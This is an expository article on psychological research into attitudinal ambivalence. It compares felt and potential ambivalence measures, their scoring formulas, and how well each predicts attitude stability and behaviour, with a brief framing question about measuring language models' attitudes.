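# Felt and potential ambivalence in people, and whether direct and indirect measures of language models' attitudes diverge in the same way

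## Two ways to measure mixed attitudes

In psychology, an attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad, to some degree. The thing evaluated, called the attitude object, can be almost anything, such as capital punishment, a hamburger chain or one's mother. An attitude is ambivalent when it includes both positive and negative evaluations of the same object, as when somebody thinks a new motorway will save time but ruin a valley. Psychologists have studied ambivalence in this sense since the early 1970s. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Cavazza, Pillaud and Butera, 2019), a guide to that literature, sorts the ways of measuring it into two main kinds. Researchers measure felt, or subjective, ambivalence by asking people how torn they feel. They measure potential, or objective, ambivalence by asking people to rate the good and bad sides of the object separately and then computing how much the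 two ratings conflict.

In people, the two scores correlate only modestly. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can similarly ask a model to describe its attitude toward a topic or task, or infer that attitude from other things the model does. Whether these two methods also diverge is an open question, and answering it requires being precise about what each human measure includes.

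### The trouble with the midpoint

For most of the twentieth century, researchers placed attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive, with neutral in the middle. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, trace this practice back to Thurstone's work in the late 1920s. Someone with no opinion of a politician will mark the midpoint of such a bipolar scale, but so may someone who admires the politician's courage and detests the policies. In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan described this as the "ambivalence-indifference problem", because a single rating doesn't show whether a person has no feelings or conflicting ones. Priester and Petty use Hamlet as their example. He both longs for death and dreads it, and a mark near the middle of a scale might correctly record his overall leaning but not the conflict between those feelings.

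People who are unsure also choose the midpoint. According to Cavazza and colleagues, Klopfer and Madden tested in 1980 whether respondents choose the middle option to express indifference, uncertainty or ambivalence, and found that they often use it to express ambivalence. Attitude researchers had long tended to discard such information. In a 1995 chapter that gave the field its most popular formula, Thompson, Zanna and Griffin note that the traditional view treated inconsistencies within an attitude as measurement error.

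To remedy this, Kaplan split the scale into two, one for positive evaluation and one for negative, each running from none to a maximum. Respondents answer each of these split scales while disregarding the other side. Priester and Petty had 323 psychology students use split scales from 0 to 10 to rate objects that included legalized abortion, White Castle hamburgers, neutral-toned wall paint and "your mother". For the negative scale, they told students to "ignore any positive thoughts and feelings that you might have". Half the students rated all the negative sides first, and the other half rated all the positive sides first.

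This method depends mostly on respondents following the instruction to ignore the other side. A respondent who weighs the good against the bad before answering gives the old bipolar judgment twice. When people follow the instruction, the difference between the two ratings still shows which way they lean, so little information is lost. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, checked this with 100 German students who rated a fictitious person. The positive rating minus the negative one correlated at .82 with a separate scale of how likeable the person seemed.

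A long-standing worry about this method is that asking for the bad side of something may prompt people to come up with one. Bell, Esses and Maio responded in 1996 with an open-ended version that doesn't require anyone to give a negative reaction. As Cavazza and colleagues describe it, participants list the adjectives or emotions they associate with the object and rate how good or bad each one is, and the researcher then combines the ratings.

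### Asking about the conflict itself

The questions for felt ambivalence are much simpler. Priester and Petty asked their students how conflicted, how mixed and how indecisive their reactions to each object were, again from 0 to 10, and averaged the answers. Following an old division of attitudes into three parts, they chose "conflicted" to stand for feeling, "mixed" for thought and "indecisive" for inclination to act. Their questions have become the most widely used direct measure of ambivalence. Riketta cut these to two items, on which students placed themselves between mixed and clear feelings and between contradictory and consistent beliefs.

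These questions require the respondent to notice a conflict, decide whether the word fits and choose a number for it. The split scales require none of this, but the researcher must decide how to combine the two ratings into one measure of conflict. Psychologists have proposed at least half a dozen ways to do this.

### From two ratings to one score

The formulas are easiest to compare when the two ratings are labeled by size rather than as positive and negative. Priester and Petty call the larger rating the dominant reaction, D, and the smaller one the conflicting reaction, C. Someone who rates an object's good side 10 and its bad side 4 has D = 10 and C = 4, as does someone who rates them 4 and 10. If the ratings are equal, C = D. If P is the positive rating and N is the negative one, then C + D = P + N and D − C = |P − N|.

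Kaplan's own index subtracts the difference between the positive and negative reactions from their total: (P + N) − |P − N|. In terms of C and D, this is (C + D) − (D − C), or 2C. Measured this way, ambivalence rises with the strength of the weaker reaction and does not depend on the strength of the dominant one.

An older approach also counts the dominant reaction. In 1951 Brown and Farber, working on frustration, argued that two opposed tendencies frustrate most when they are equally strong, and that frustration between equal tendencies grows with their strength. Scott adapted their equation to attitudes in the 1960s as C²/D. A stronger dominant reaction (D) lowers this score, because someone with an overwhelming preference is less torn.

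Katz, Hass and their colleagues studied white Americans' mixed attitudes towards Black Americans. They multiplied the two ratings (C × D), so a larger D raises the score. Hass later advised against the formula.

Thompson and colleagues built theirs, the similarity-intensity index, from two requirements: ambivalence should rise as the two sides become more alike, and it should rise as both become more intense. They took the average of the ratings as the intensity and subtracted the difference between them: (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. In terms of C and D this is (C + D)/2 − (D − C), or (3C − D)/2. So a point on the weaker side adds three times as much as a point on the stronger side takes away. (Some papers drop the division by two and write 3C − D, which doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged.)

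Priester and Petty compare two attitudes that share a conflicting reaction of 2, but the dominant reaction is 5 in one and 2 in the other. The table gives their scores, along with those of two attitudes that get the same score on a bipolar scale. The indices have different units, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Index | Formula | C = 2, D = 5 | C = 2, D = 2 | P = N = 0 | P = N = 10 |
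|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 2C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Scott | C²/D | 0.8 | 2 | undefined | 10 |
| Cross-product | C × D | 10 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Similarity-intensity | (3C − D)/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The two attitudes are equally ambivalent on Kaplan's index. The evenly balanced attitude is more ambivalent on Scott's index and the similarity-intensity index, while the lopsided attitude is more ambivalent on the cross-product.

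The last two columns show the purpose of the split scales. A person who feels nothing either way and a person with the strongest possible feelings both ways both score at the midpoint of a bipolar scale, since P − N is zero for each, but they score 0 and 10 on the similarity-intensity index. Scott's formula divides zero by zero for complete indifference, so Priester and Petty had to leave 121 of their 2,166 observations out of the calculations that used it.

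The similarity-intensity index also behaves oddly at the low end. A person who gives an object 10 for its good side and 0 for its bad side scores −5, well below the 0 of somebody who feels nothing. Taken literally, these scores make indifference more ambivalent than wholehearted approval. Whether that is a flaw depends on how one views attitudes based on few or weak reactions. Scott wanted a measure that could tell one-sided attitudes apart, so he proposed another formula, (2C + 1)/(C + D + 2). When there are no conflicting reactions (C = 0), it gives 1/3 to somebody with one good thing to say (D = 1) and 1/12 to somebody with ten (D = 10). Glen Hass objected that the person with one reason is uncertain, not ambivalent. Priester and Petty replied that such a person might suspect undiscovered drawbacks and might feel torn as a result. The formulas cannot settle this disagreement because each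 is built on an assumption about what ambivalence is.

Priester and Petty then built their own formula, the gradual threshold model, by working backwards from what people reported feeling. Riketta prints it as 5C^0.4 − D^(1/C), where C is the conflicting reaction and D is the dominant one. The score climbs quickly with the first few points of conflicting reaction and more slowly after that. The dominant reaction lowers the score noticeably only while the conflicting reaction is small.

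### How much the choice of formula matters

In most data sets, the indices give similar results. Riketta collected 46 correlations between indices from three earlier papers and found a median of .85, with 39 of the 46 above .70. The correlations ranged from .34 to .98, and those involving the cross-product index were lower, with a median of .71.

The indices can correlate at .85 in general and still flatly disagree in the table. Every formula gives a higher score when the conflicting reaction grows, and that reaction varies a great deal in a survey that covers mothers, wall paint and abortion. The table holds it fixed at 2, which removes this source of agreement. A study that compares attitudes with similarly strong conflicting reactions can therefore get quite different results from different indices.

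Priester and Petty show the problem this can cause. In 1992 Bargh and colleagues used Kaplan's index to test whether ambivalent attitudes come to mind more slowly. They had one group rate a set of words, timed another group's responses to the same words, and found slower responses to the ambivalent ones. But suppose two of the words had been rated like the two attitudes in the table. A slower response to the balanced one would fit the hypothesis under the similarity-intensity index, a slower response to the lopsided one would fit it under the cross-product, and no difference would fit it under Kaplan's index. A researcher who chose the formula after seeing the data could therefore make any of these results fit the hypothesis.

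One way to judge the formulas is to create ambivalence on purpose and see which scores change. Riketta described the fictitious person with four adjectives, supposedly from four acquaintances, and varied how many were bad, from none to four. Two good and two bad adjectives produced the highest average on every index and on the direct questions. The mix of adjectives explained 21 per cent of the variation in Kaplan's index, the highest figure, 16 per cent in the direct questions, and 12 per cent in Scott's second formula, the lowest. There were only twenty students for each mix, too few to put much trust in that ranking. The cross-product did about as well overall as the similarity-intensity index, but it barely separated an even split from a three-to-one split, the comparison for which an ambivalence score would be most useful.

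### What a single score can hide

Locke and Braun (2009), in *Ambivalence versus Valence*, raise a more basic objection to all of these formulas. An ambivalence index can seem to predict an outcome when one of its components accounts for all of the prediction.

For people who like an object more than they dislike it, N is the conflicting reaction, so their similarity-intensity score is (3N − P)/2 and mostly follows the negative rating. For people who dislike the object on balance, the score is (3P − N)/2 and mostly follows the positive rating. If nearly everyone in the sample likes the object on balance, the "ambivalence" score therefore mostly measures negativity.

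Locke and Braun found this among 286 students at the University of Idaho, who rated six behaviours and reported how much they engaged in them. Students who were positive about regular exercise outnumbered those who were negative by 51 to 1, while students who were negative about cheating in exams outnumbered those who were positive by 29 to 1. Among students who were positive about a behaviour, the ambivalence index correlated with the negative rating at .94 or higher. Among those who were negative, it correlated as closely with the positive rating. More ambivalence went with less exercise, a less careful diet and fewer blood donations, but with more drinking and more cheating. Someone who saw only the first three results might have concluded that ambivalence discourages people from acting, and someone who saw only the last two might have concluded that it weakens their restraint.

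A simpler account fits all six behaviours. People did more of what they rated positively and less of what they rated negatively, and the interaction between the two ratings explained less than one per cent of additional variance. Among students who were negative about exercise, the correlation between the index and exercising reversed to +.57, but there can have been only about five of these students, since positive students outnumbered them 51 to 1.

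As a remedy, Locke and Braun propose first predicting the outcome from P and N as separate quantities, then adding a term for which of the two is larger, and then adding the interactions between this term and the ratings. Including ambivalence is justified if the interactions improve the prediction. They also consider the reply that ambivalence might be the real cause and the separate ratings its by-products. They reject it because the ambivalence index is computed from the two ratings and so presupposes them.

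The objection is weaker when the goal is to predict felt conflict. Interactions improved the prediction of conflicted feelings, at least marginally, for every behaviour except exercise, and the index did about as well as the more flexible model for a low-fat diet, television and cheating. Some of the index's assumptions still failed. Students with stronger positive views of giving blood, for example, reported less conflict about it, and Locke and Braun suspect that agreeing with everybody else makes people complacent. A different formula would not have helped, since the three indices they compared correlated at .96 or more in their data. It does help to keep the two ratings and analyse them alongside any index computed from them.

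### Judging an attitude and answering from it

The contrast between felt and potential ambivalence is one case of a wider distinction between meta-judgmental and operative measures, which Bassili drew in 1996. *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (Miller and Peterson, 2004) explains this distinction for political scientists. Meta-judgmental measures, which Miller and Peterson call "meta-attitudinal", ask people to assess their own attitude, so the answer is a judgment about a judgment. Operative measures derive a property of the attitude from how people answer questions about the object or how they retrieve what they know about it.

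The distinction is clearest for accessibility, the ease with which an opinion comes to mind. For a meta-judgmental measure, people are asked "Did your opinion come to mind slowly, quickly or neither slow nor quickly?" An operative measure is the time between the end of a question and the start of the answer. For ambivalence, Bassili used a meta-judgmental measure, asking people how much conflict they felt between an issue's good and bad sides. Lavine used an operative one, based on the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys in which voters say in their own words what they like and dislike about each candidate. He counted the likes and dislikes and put the totals into the similarity-intensity formula, so interviewers didn't have to mention conflict. A voter with four likes and three dislikes scores 3.5 − 1, or 2.5.

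Bassili preferred operative measures, partly because in his data they better predicted which attitudes would last. Miller and Peterson do not accept this preference as a general rule. They cite research in which people's self-assessments were informative even when factually wrong, and Holbrook and Krosnick's finding that the two kinds of measure predicted different outcomes. If that is right, the two kinds measure different things, and researchers have to choose between them based on the question they are asking.

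Miller and Peterson list among the advantages of operative measures that they avoid the distortions of self-perception and can reach unconscious parts of thinking. That is plausible for response times, but much less so for split scales. Potential ambivalence measures conflict indirectly, in that no question mentions conflict, but the researcher infers it from two deliberate self-reports. The respondent has to look inward to rate the good side and then the bad side. Someone who wants to seem fair-minded can raise both ratings, and someone who would rather not admit a dislike can rate the bad side 0. The formula does not correct for either distortion, so both affect the score.

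Other methods don't rely on what people say. Cavazza and colleagues describe one that Schneider, van Harreveld and co-workers published in 2015. Participants use a mouse to rate objects on a screen while the computer records the cursor's path. The path is pulled more strongly toward the opposing option when people have mixed views about the object.

There is also evidence of a conflict that neither questionnaire detects. Petty and colleagues studied people who had recently changed their minds, on the theory that the old attitude stays in memory beside the new one. According to Cavazza and colleagues, these people showed no extra ambivalence when asked how torn they were or in their separate ratings, but they examined new information on the topic more thoroughly, as ambivalent people tend to do.

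## Why people's two scores agree only modestly

One of the standard estimates of how closely potential and felt ambivalence agree comes from the students who rated wall paint and White Castle hamburgers for Priester and Petty. They completed the split scales and the felt-ambivalence questions about 30 minutes apart, in random order. Of the 323 students, 95 rated six objects and 228 rated those six plus affirmative action.

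Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, and that habit alone would make the two scores rise together. Priester and Petty therefore removed each student's own average level from both scores before correlating them. The resulting correlations show whether a student whose ratings imply more conflict about abortion than about her mother also reports feeling more torn about abortion. They were moderate. The similarity-intensity index correlated with felt ambivalence at .44, Scott's two formulas at .43 and .38, Kaplan's index at .41 and the cross-product at .36.

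Thompson and colleagues had found similar correlations with other objects and other scales, .40 for their own index and .21 for the cross-product. In 2004 Riketta pooled 27 independent studies and found a correlation of .44. Gebauer, Maio and Pakizeh (2013), in *Feeling Torn When Everything Seems Right*, square this to get an overlap of 19 per cent. The score computed from people's ratings therefore leaves about four-fifths of the variation in how torn they feel unexplained. Early researchers had assumed that anyone with mixed evaluations would feel torn, as *Wanting other attitudes* (DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues, 2014) recounts.

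### A better formula barely helps

One possible reason is that the old formulas may combine the two ratings in a way that doesn't match how people feel conflict. If so, a better formula should make the scores agree more closely. Priester and Petty looked for one by sorting their students' answers by the strength of the conflicting reaction. Where students reported no conflicting reaction, a stronger dominant reaction went with less felt ambivalence (r = −.22). The correlation halved to −.11 where the conflicting reaction was 1 out of 10, and was too weak to detect from 2 upwards.

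The conflicting reaction mattered throughout, but with diminishing returns. Felt ambivalence grew roughly in line with C to the power .42.

None of the earlier formulas behaves like this, but the gradual threshold model does. Its general form is:

A = 5C^p − D^(1/C)

Here A is the predicted felt ambivalence and p is a number below 1, about .4 in this experiment. Both C and D have 1 added to them before they enter the formula. A person with no conflicting reaction therefore has C = 1, so the exponent 1/C is also 1 and the formula subtracts all of D. As C grows, the exponent shrinks and the formula subtracts less.

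If a person's dominant reaction rises from 5 to 10 on the original scale and p is .4, predicted ambivalence falls by 5 points when the conflicting reaction is 0, by 0.9 when it is 1, by 0.4 when it is 2 and by 0.2 when it is 4. Increases in the conflicting reaction have diminishing returns. With a dominant reaction of 5, raising the conflicting reaction from 0 to 2 adds almost 7 points to the predicted score, and raising it from 2 to 4 adds only about 2 more.

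Priester and Petty then tested the model on 151 new students, who read lists of up to seven good and seven bad traits for each of 16 fictitious people. As in the first experiment, a longer list of dominant traits reduced felt ambivalence when there were no conflicting traits (r = −.27), reduced it slightly when there was one (−.10), and made no difference when there were more. Because the researchers assigned the traits this time, they could also conclude that conflicting information causes people to feel torn, which the first experiment could not establish.

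The new formula clearly improves the description of how felt conflict rises and levels off, but it does very little to close the gap between the two scores. In the first experiment it correlated with felt ambivalence at .42, slightly below the similarity-intensity index, even though it was derived from those data. In the later experiments it reached .52, against .50 for the index. The best available formula still leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, so most of the gap must come from something other than how potential ambivalence is calculated.

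### Having both sides in mind at once

A person can hold two opposed evaluations without thinking of both at once. *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency* (Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna, 2002) proposes that this is why the two measures agree only modestly. Mixed evaluations give a person the potential to feel ambivalent, and the feeling follows when both evaluations come to mind together. For example, someone watching a programme about capital punishment may feel torn between a wish for vengeance and a respect for all life, then stop feeling torn when the programme ends and their attention moves elsewhere. Split scales could give the same score at both moments.

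To test this, they measured how readily both sides come to mind. They telephoned 198 students at the University of Waterloo and asked about capital punishment and abortion. For each issue, they asked three pairs of one-sided questions, such as how favourable and how unfavourable the student's evaluation was. The interviewer pressed the space bar after finishing each question and again when the student began to answer, and the computer recorded the time in between. About 15 per cent of the timings were unusable, for instance because the student had asked for clarification.

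Newby-Clark and colleagues converted each time into a speed by taking its reciprocal. They then applied the formula they used for the ratings, C²/D, squaring the slower speed and dividing by the faster one. A student who takes one second on each side scores 1, one who takes two seconds on each scores .5, and one who takes one second on one side and two on the other scores .25. This score, called simultaneous accessibility, is high only when both evaluations come to mind quickly and at similar speeds. For felt ambivalence, students rated how much they agreed that they had strong mixed emotions about the issue and that they did not feel torn about it, with the second rating reversed.

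Timing thoughts over the phone is imprecise, because students could start thinking before the question ended and some may have had a television on. A second study used a laboratory computer that displayed the question and the possible answers, then started timing when it showed the name of the issue. The researchers dropped 26 of the 95 students for not following this complicated procedure.

The table gives the results of both studies, with slopes in standard deviations. A slope of .32 means that students one standard deviation above average in potential ambivalence were about a third of a standard deviation above average in felt ambivalence. "High" and "low" refer to simultaneous accessibility one standard deviation above and below the mean.

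| Study and issue | Overall correlation | Slope, high accessibility | Slope, low accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, capital punishment | .18 | .32 | .04 |
| Telephone, abortion | .39 | .55 | .19 |
| Laboratory, capital punishment | .29 | .60 | .06 |
| Laboratory, abortion | .35 | .46 | .15 |

In all four rows, when both sides came to mind quickly, students' ratings were a much better predictor of how torn they felt. Otherwise, only the telephone figure for abortion was distinguishable from zero.

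People who answer quickly may simply have thought hard about the issue, and such people could differ from others in many ways. So in a third study, Newby-Clark and colleagues tried to make both evaluations come to mind more easily. They recruited 154 women who had shown at least some ambivalence about abortion. They chose women because, in an earlier survey, women had rated the issue as more important than men had. All the participants had completed the split scales some weeks before. In the laboratory, one group completed the scales again and then copied their answers onto two more questionnaires, supposedly for other researchers. The other group went straight to the questions about felt ambivalence. The copying made both evaluations come to mind faster without changing the evaluations themselves.

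Copying also made the two scores agree better, but only among women who cared more about consistency. Everyone filled in a questionnaire on preference for consistency, which asks people to agree or disagree with statements such as "It doesn't bother me much if my actions are inconsistent". Among women whose preference for consistency was one standard deviation above the mean, the slope was .77 after copying and .05 without it. Among women one standard deviation below the mean, copying made no difference. Having both sides in mind seems to make people feel conflicted mainly if they dislike being inconsistent.

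The .77 may instead reflect women choosing answers about their feelings to match what they had written, since they had just written out both sides three times. Those who like to look consistent would be most likely to do this. The experiment cannot separate such matching from a genuine feeling of being torn. But matching does not easily explain the first two studies, in which nobody rehearsed their answers and the link still depended on how quickly people answered.

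How closely the two scores agree can also depend on what people have just read. In *When Objective Ambivalence Predicts Subjective Ambivalence*, Ng, See and Wallace (2022) had 136 students in Singapore give separate positive and negative ratings of flu vaccination, read a message in favour of it and then report how conflicted they felt. Across the whole group, the two scores were unrelated (r = .09). People judge vaccination mostly on facts, and among students who read a factual message, higher potential ambivalence went with higher felt ambivalence. This was not true of students whose message mentioned happiness and excitement, and if anything the relation ran the other way. Ng and colleagues suggest that a message suited to the topic brings the reader's own conflicting reactions to mind. In their last two studies, this happened mainly when the message went against what the reader already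 thought.

### Conflicts that the ratings leave out

Accessibility helps to explain why people with mixed ratings may not feel torn. But people can also feel torn without giving mixed ratings. The correlation of −.22 came from students who reported nothing on the weaker side, and some of them felt more torn than others.

In *Whence Univalent Ambivalence?*, Priester, Petty and Park (2007) tested an earlier suggestion that people who know only good or only bad things about something can still feel torn because they suspect there is another side they have not yet seen. They showed 79 students either one or seven comments about a fictitious product, all good or all bad. Students who saw one comment expected the product to have unknown qualities of the opposite kind more strongly than those who saw seven (5.3 against 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 10), and they felt more torn (5.5 against 3.3). The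 researchers repeated the experiment with 63 students, using only good comments, and also asked whether the students knew of any drawbacks. Hardly any students in either group did, yet those who saw one comment again felt more torn. Suspicion of unknown drawbacks statistically accounted for the whole difference in how torn the two groups felt.

One weakness is that the students answered the question about unknown qualities just before the questions about feeling torn, so it may have prompted them to think of such qualities. Question order can't fully explain the results, though, because the −.22 came from students who weren't asked about unknown qualities. Someone who suspects that an object has bad qualities they don't know about can truthfully rate its bad side 0 and still feel torn about it.

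Doubt about one's own reactions can reduce felt ambivalence if it applies to only one side. DeMarree, Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Reducing Subjective Ambivalence by Creating Doubt*, gave 142 students four good and four bad traits of a fictitious man, James. After each list, the students learned whether it came from someone who knew James well, such as a colleague of five years, or someone who barely knew him, such as the courier who delivers to his workplace. On a scale from 1 to 9, felt ambivalence averaged 5.8 when both sources knew him well, 5.3 when only one did, and 6.0 when neither did. Potential ambivalence did not differ reliably between the groups. Doubting one side gives a person a reason to favour the other, but doubting both gives no more reason to favour either side than trusting both does. Felt ambivalence was only about half to three-quarters of a point lower when one source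 was doubtful than in the other two conditions, but an earlier experiment with 115 students showed the same pattern more strongly.

Priester and Petty reported in 2001 that people also feel more torn when they think somebody they like disagrees with them, beyond what their own positive and negative reactions predict. DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues looked at whether people also feel torn when they have one attitude and want another. They asked 133 Stanford students about exercise, and half wanted a different attitude from the one they had, nearly always a more positive one. The larger the gap between the two attitudes, the more torn the students felt, even after the researchers controlled for potential ambivalence.

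In a later study, the same researchers compared the two sources directly by asking 122 students about safe sex. People in a pilot group had said that disagreeing with a romantic partner on this topic would bother them more than disagreeing with anyone else. Two gaps predicted felt ambivalence: the gap between the students' actual and desired attitudes, and the gap between their own attitudes and their partner's. The evidence for the partner's influence was weaker, because the effect disappeared when the researchers analysed the attitudes themselves instead of the computed gaps.

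An experiment on attitudes toward taxing junk food gives firmer evidence. DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues told some of 90 American adults that people with a different opinion from theirs tended to be independent thinkers and good managers of their own lives, and told the rest the same about people who shared their opinion. The first group felt more torn (3.6 against 2.2), but potential ambivalence, which is based on the good and bad sides that people reported, did not change. The data do not show whether wanting another attitude made people feel torn or feeling torn made them want another attitude.

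Two good qualities can clash if they belong to different kinds of person. Gebauer and colleagues give the example of somebody who is both highly intelligent and very humble. They had 32 students read about 20 fictitious people, each with two traits. The students felt more ambivalent when the two traits fitted together badly in meaning, and this effect was independent of any clash between good and bad.

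Agreement between the two scores also depends on whether people have to make a decision about the topic, and most students who answer a questionnaire about capital punishment do not. Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld (2026), in *The experience of recurring ambivalence and its relation to effortful problem-focused coping*, describe a large experience-sampling study, in which people report their thoughts and feelings repeatedly during everyday life. Potential ambivalence about a topic lay dormant, and people felt torn only when they had to make a difficult decision about it and the possible outcomes became salient. This fits the evidence on accessibility, because a choice makes it hard to think about one side alone. An earlier finding was that choosing between two options brings the scores closer together. Ng and colleagues explain this similarly, suggesting that choosing makes people aware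 of what they give up with each option.

### How much of the gap is noise?

It is possible that the two scores agree better than they appear to, and that imprecise scales hide it. Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them, even if the things they measure go together perfectly. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

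Reliability is the share of a score's variation that does not come from random error. For their first experiment, Priester and Petty report a reliability of .6 for felt ambivalence, estimated from how well the three answers agreed. They give no figure for potential ambivalence, which rested on a single pair of ratings for each object. If its reliability was also .6, even a perfect true correlation would have produced an observed correlation of only .60, the square root of .6 × .6. The observed correlation of .44 would then imply a true correlation of .44/.60, or about .73.

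Judging by the first experiment's figures alone, noise could explain everything, and the true correlation could be 1. The reliability of potential ambivalence would then have to be about .32, since .6 × .32 is roughly the square of .44. This seems low for ratings of objects as different as mothers and wall paint, but it isn't absurd. When Newby-Clark and colleagues asked about a single issue with three pairs of questions, the scores from different pairs sometimes correlated at little more than .30.

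Noise alone is a much less plausible explanation when ambivalence is measured better. Newby-Clark and colleagues averaged their three pairs, which raises the reliability of potential ambivalence to at least about .56, and their two questions about felt ambivalence agreed well enough to imply a reliability above .8. Correcting the telephone results for these reliabilities raises the correlation from .39 to at most about .58 for abortion, and from .18 to at most about .26 for capital punishment. Noise in the felt scale can't explain why the correlation was lower for capital punishment, because the two felt questions agreed with each other better on that topic than on abortion.

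Measurement error is even less able to explain the modest agreement in the experiments with fictitious people. The felt scale had a reliability of .9, and Priester and Petty fixed the number of good and bad traits themselves, so perfect agreement would have produced a correlation of about .95. The highest correlation they found was .52. A count of traits misses differences in how much a trait such as "loud-mouthed" bothers each reader, but those differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

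Noise weakens some of the evidence for other causes. When researchers control for potential ambivalence with an imprecise score, they remove only part of its influence. Anything that correlates with the rest, such as wanting a different attitude, will then seem to explain more than it does. The experiments with James, the product comments and the junk-food tax avoid this problem because the researchers raised or lowered felt ambivalence directly. Noise in the split scales also cannot explain the effect of copying out answers about abortion, because the women had given the ratings used in that analysis weeks earlier, and nothing they did in the laboratory could have made those ratings more precise.

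People's felt and potential ambivalence scores usually correlate at between .2 and .5. The agreement improves when people have both sides in mind at once, such as after they rehearse both evaluations or when a decision is due. Some things, such as a reason to distrust one side, also change how torn people feel without changing their ratings. A language model's scores would diverge in the same way only if they had a similarly modest positive correlation that rose under similar conditions. A low correlation alone would not be enough, because random answers would also produce one.

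## Which measure predicts lasting attitudes and behaviour in people

Felt and potential ambivalence overlap so little that one may predict people's later attitudes and behaviour much better than the other. Psychologists study this as a question of attitude strength. A strong attitude lasts and affects what people think and do. Ambivalence should weaken an attitude in both respects, because someone with reasons on both sides can lean one way on Monday and the other on Friday, depending on which reasons come to mind.

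One test of an attitude's strength is its stability over time. Researchers ask people for the same overall evaluation twice, weeks or months apart, and check whether those who were more ambivalent the first time changed their answers more.

The other test concerns behaviour. It isn't enough to ask whether ambivalent people do more or less of something, since that may only reflect how much they like it. Researchers ask instead whether an attitude is a worse guide to behaviour when it is ambivalent. Suppose that among people with no mixed feelings about exercise, each extra point on a liking scale goes with another half-hour of exercise a week, while among people who feel torn, each point goes with another ten minutes. Ambivalence then moderates the link between attitude and behaviour, which means that the strength of the link depends on how ambivalent people are. Researchers usually test for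 moderation by fitting an equation of this form:

behaviour = a + b × attitude + c × ambivalence + d × (attitude × ambivalence)

A one-point increase in attitude changes the predicted behaviour by b + d × ambivalence. If d is negative, the link between attitude and behaviour weakens as ambivalence rises. If d is zero, ambivalence doesn't change the link, even if it affects behaviour directly.

### Both measures in one study

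Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, applied both tests to felt and potential ambivalence in the same people. They surveyed British adults online three times, a month apart, starting in December 2020. The sample resembled the adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 602 people who began, 477 completed all three surveys.

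Participants rated six habits that the World Health Organization recommended to protect against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering in public and sanitizing one's hands. They rated each habit from 1 to 7 on six pairs of words, including useless–useful and unpleasant–pleasant, and the average measured their attitude. For felt ambivalence, they rated how conflicted their thoughts about the habit were and, separately, how conflicted their feelings were.

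Conner and colleagues measured potential ambivalence by comparing what people thought of the habit with how they felt about it, instead of using split scales. Two of the word pairs measured thoughts (useful, beneficial) and two measured feelings (pleasant, agreeable). A person counted as ambivalent only if the two ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, for example by finding masks useful but unpleasant. Conner and colleagues also computed a related score, inconsistency, which is the size of the gap between the two ratings whether or not they fall on opposite sides.

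Felt and potential ambivalence correlated at only .185. (The average printed beside the correlations is negative, so they probably rest on a graded version of the potential score and not the yes-or-no one.)

The table shows the results for the three measures. "Alone" means the researchers tested each measure separately. "Together" means they tested all three at once, along with five other ratings: how certain people were of their attitude, how important the habit was to them, how much they knew about the reasons for it, how far they saw it as a moral matter, and how much they had thought about it. "Yes" marks a statistically significant result in the expected direction.

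| Test | Felt ambivalence | Potential ambivalence | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with stability | −.336 | −.180 | −.221 |
| Predicts lower stability, alone | yes | yes | yes |
| Predicts lower stability, together | yes | no | yes |
| Weakens link to behaviour after one month, alone | yes | no | yes |
| Weakens link to behaviour after one month, together | no | no | yes |
| Weakens link to behaviour after two months, alone | yes | no | yes |
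| Weakens link to behaviour after two months, together | yes | no | no |

Felt ambivalence did better than potential ambivalence on both tests, but the size of that advantage and the reason for it are less clear than they appear in the table.

### What the stability result rests on

Most people's attitudes hardly changed in a month, so Conner and colleagues split people at the median stability score into a more stable and a less stable group. They report results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When they tested each measure alone, people one standard deviation higher in felt ambivalence had about half the odds of being in the more stable group. People whose thoughts and feelings were opposed had about a quarter of the odds of everyone else.

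Only felt ambivalence still mattered once all eight predictors were in the equation. However, one of the other seven was inconsistency, which comes from the same ratings as potential ambivalence and correlated with it at .61. Inconsistency is also an indirect measure, since it doesn't require people to report that their thoughts and feelings differ, and it predicted stability slightly better than felt ambivalence did. A person who rates masks 7 for usefulness and 4 for pleasantness has a gap of three points but doesn't count as ambivalent, because 4 is the midpoint. The yes-or-no score therefore left out information about stability that the ratings contained, so the result is stronger evidence against that way of scoring them than against indirect measurement.

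Another problem is that attitudes were very positive, averaging 6.1 out of 7, and people near the top of a scale have little room to move. More positive attitudes were much more stable (r = .49), and people who felt torn were less positive (r = −.43), but Conner and colleagues did not control for attitude when they predicted stability. A rough correction using their published correlations, with attitude held constant, reduces the correlation with stability from −.34 to about −.16 for felt ambivalence and from −.18 to about −.03 for potential ambivalence. Felt ambivalence is still the stronger predictor, but much of its apparent strength seems to arise because people who felt torn about masks also liked them less.

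### What the behaviour result rests on

In the second and third surveys, participants reported how consistently they had followed each habit over the past month. They reported perfect compliance in nearly half their answers, so the researchers compared perfect compliance with anything less.

Felt ambivalence weakened the link between attitude and compliance a month later. The fitted equation implies that each extra point on the attitude scale multiplied the odds of perfect compliance by about 1.9 among people who reported no conflict, but by only about 1.35 among those who reported the most conflict possible.

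Potential ambivalence had no detectable effect on the link, but the estimate was very imprecise. The slope for people with opposed thoughts and feelings was .03 lower than everyone else's, with a margin of error of about .4. The slope fell by .36 between the least and the most conflicted people on the felt scale. A drop of that size is within the margin of error, so potential ambivalence may have weakened the link as much as felt ambivalence did.

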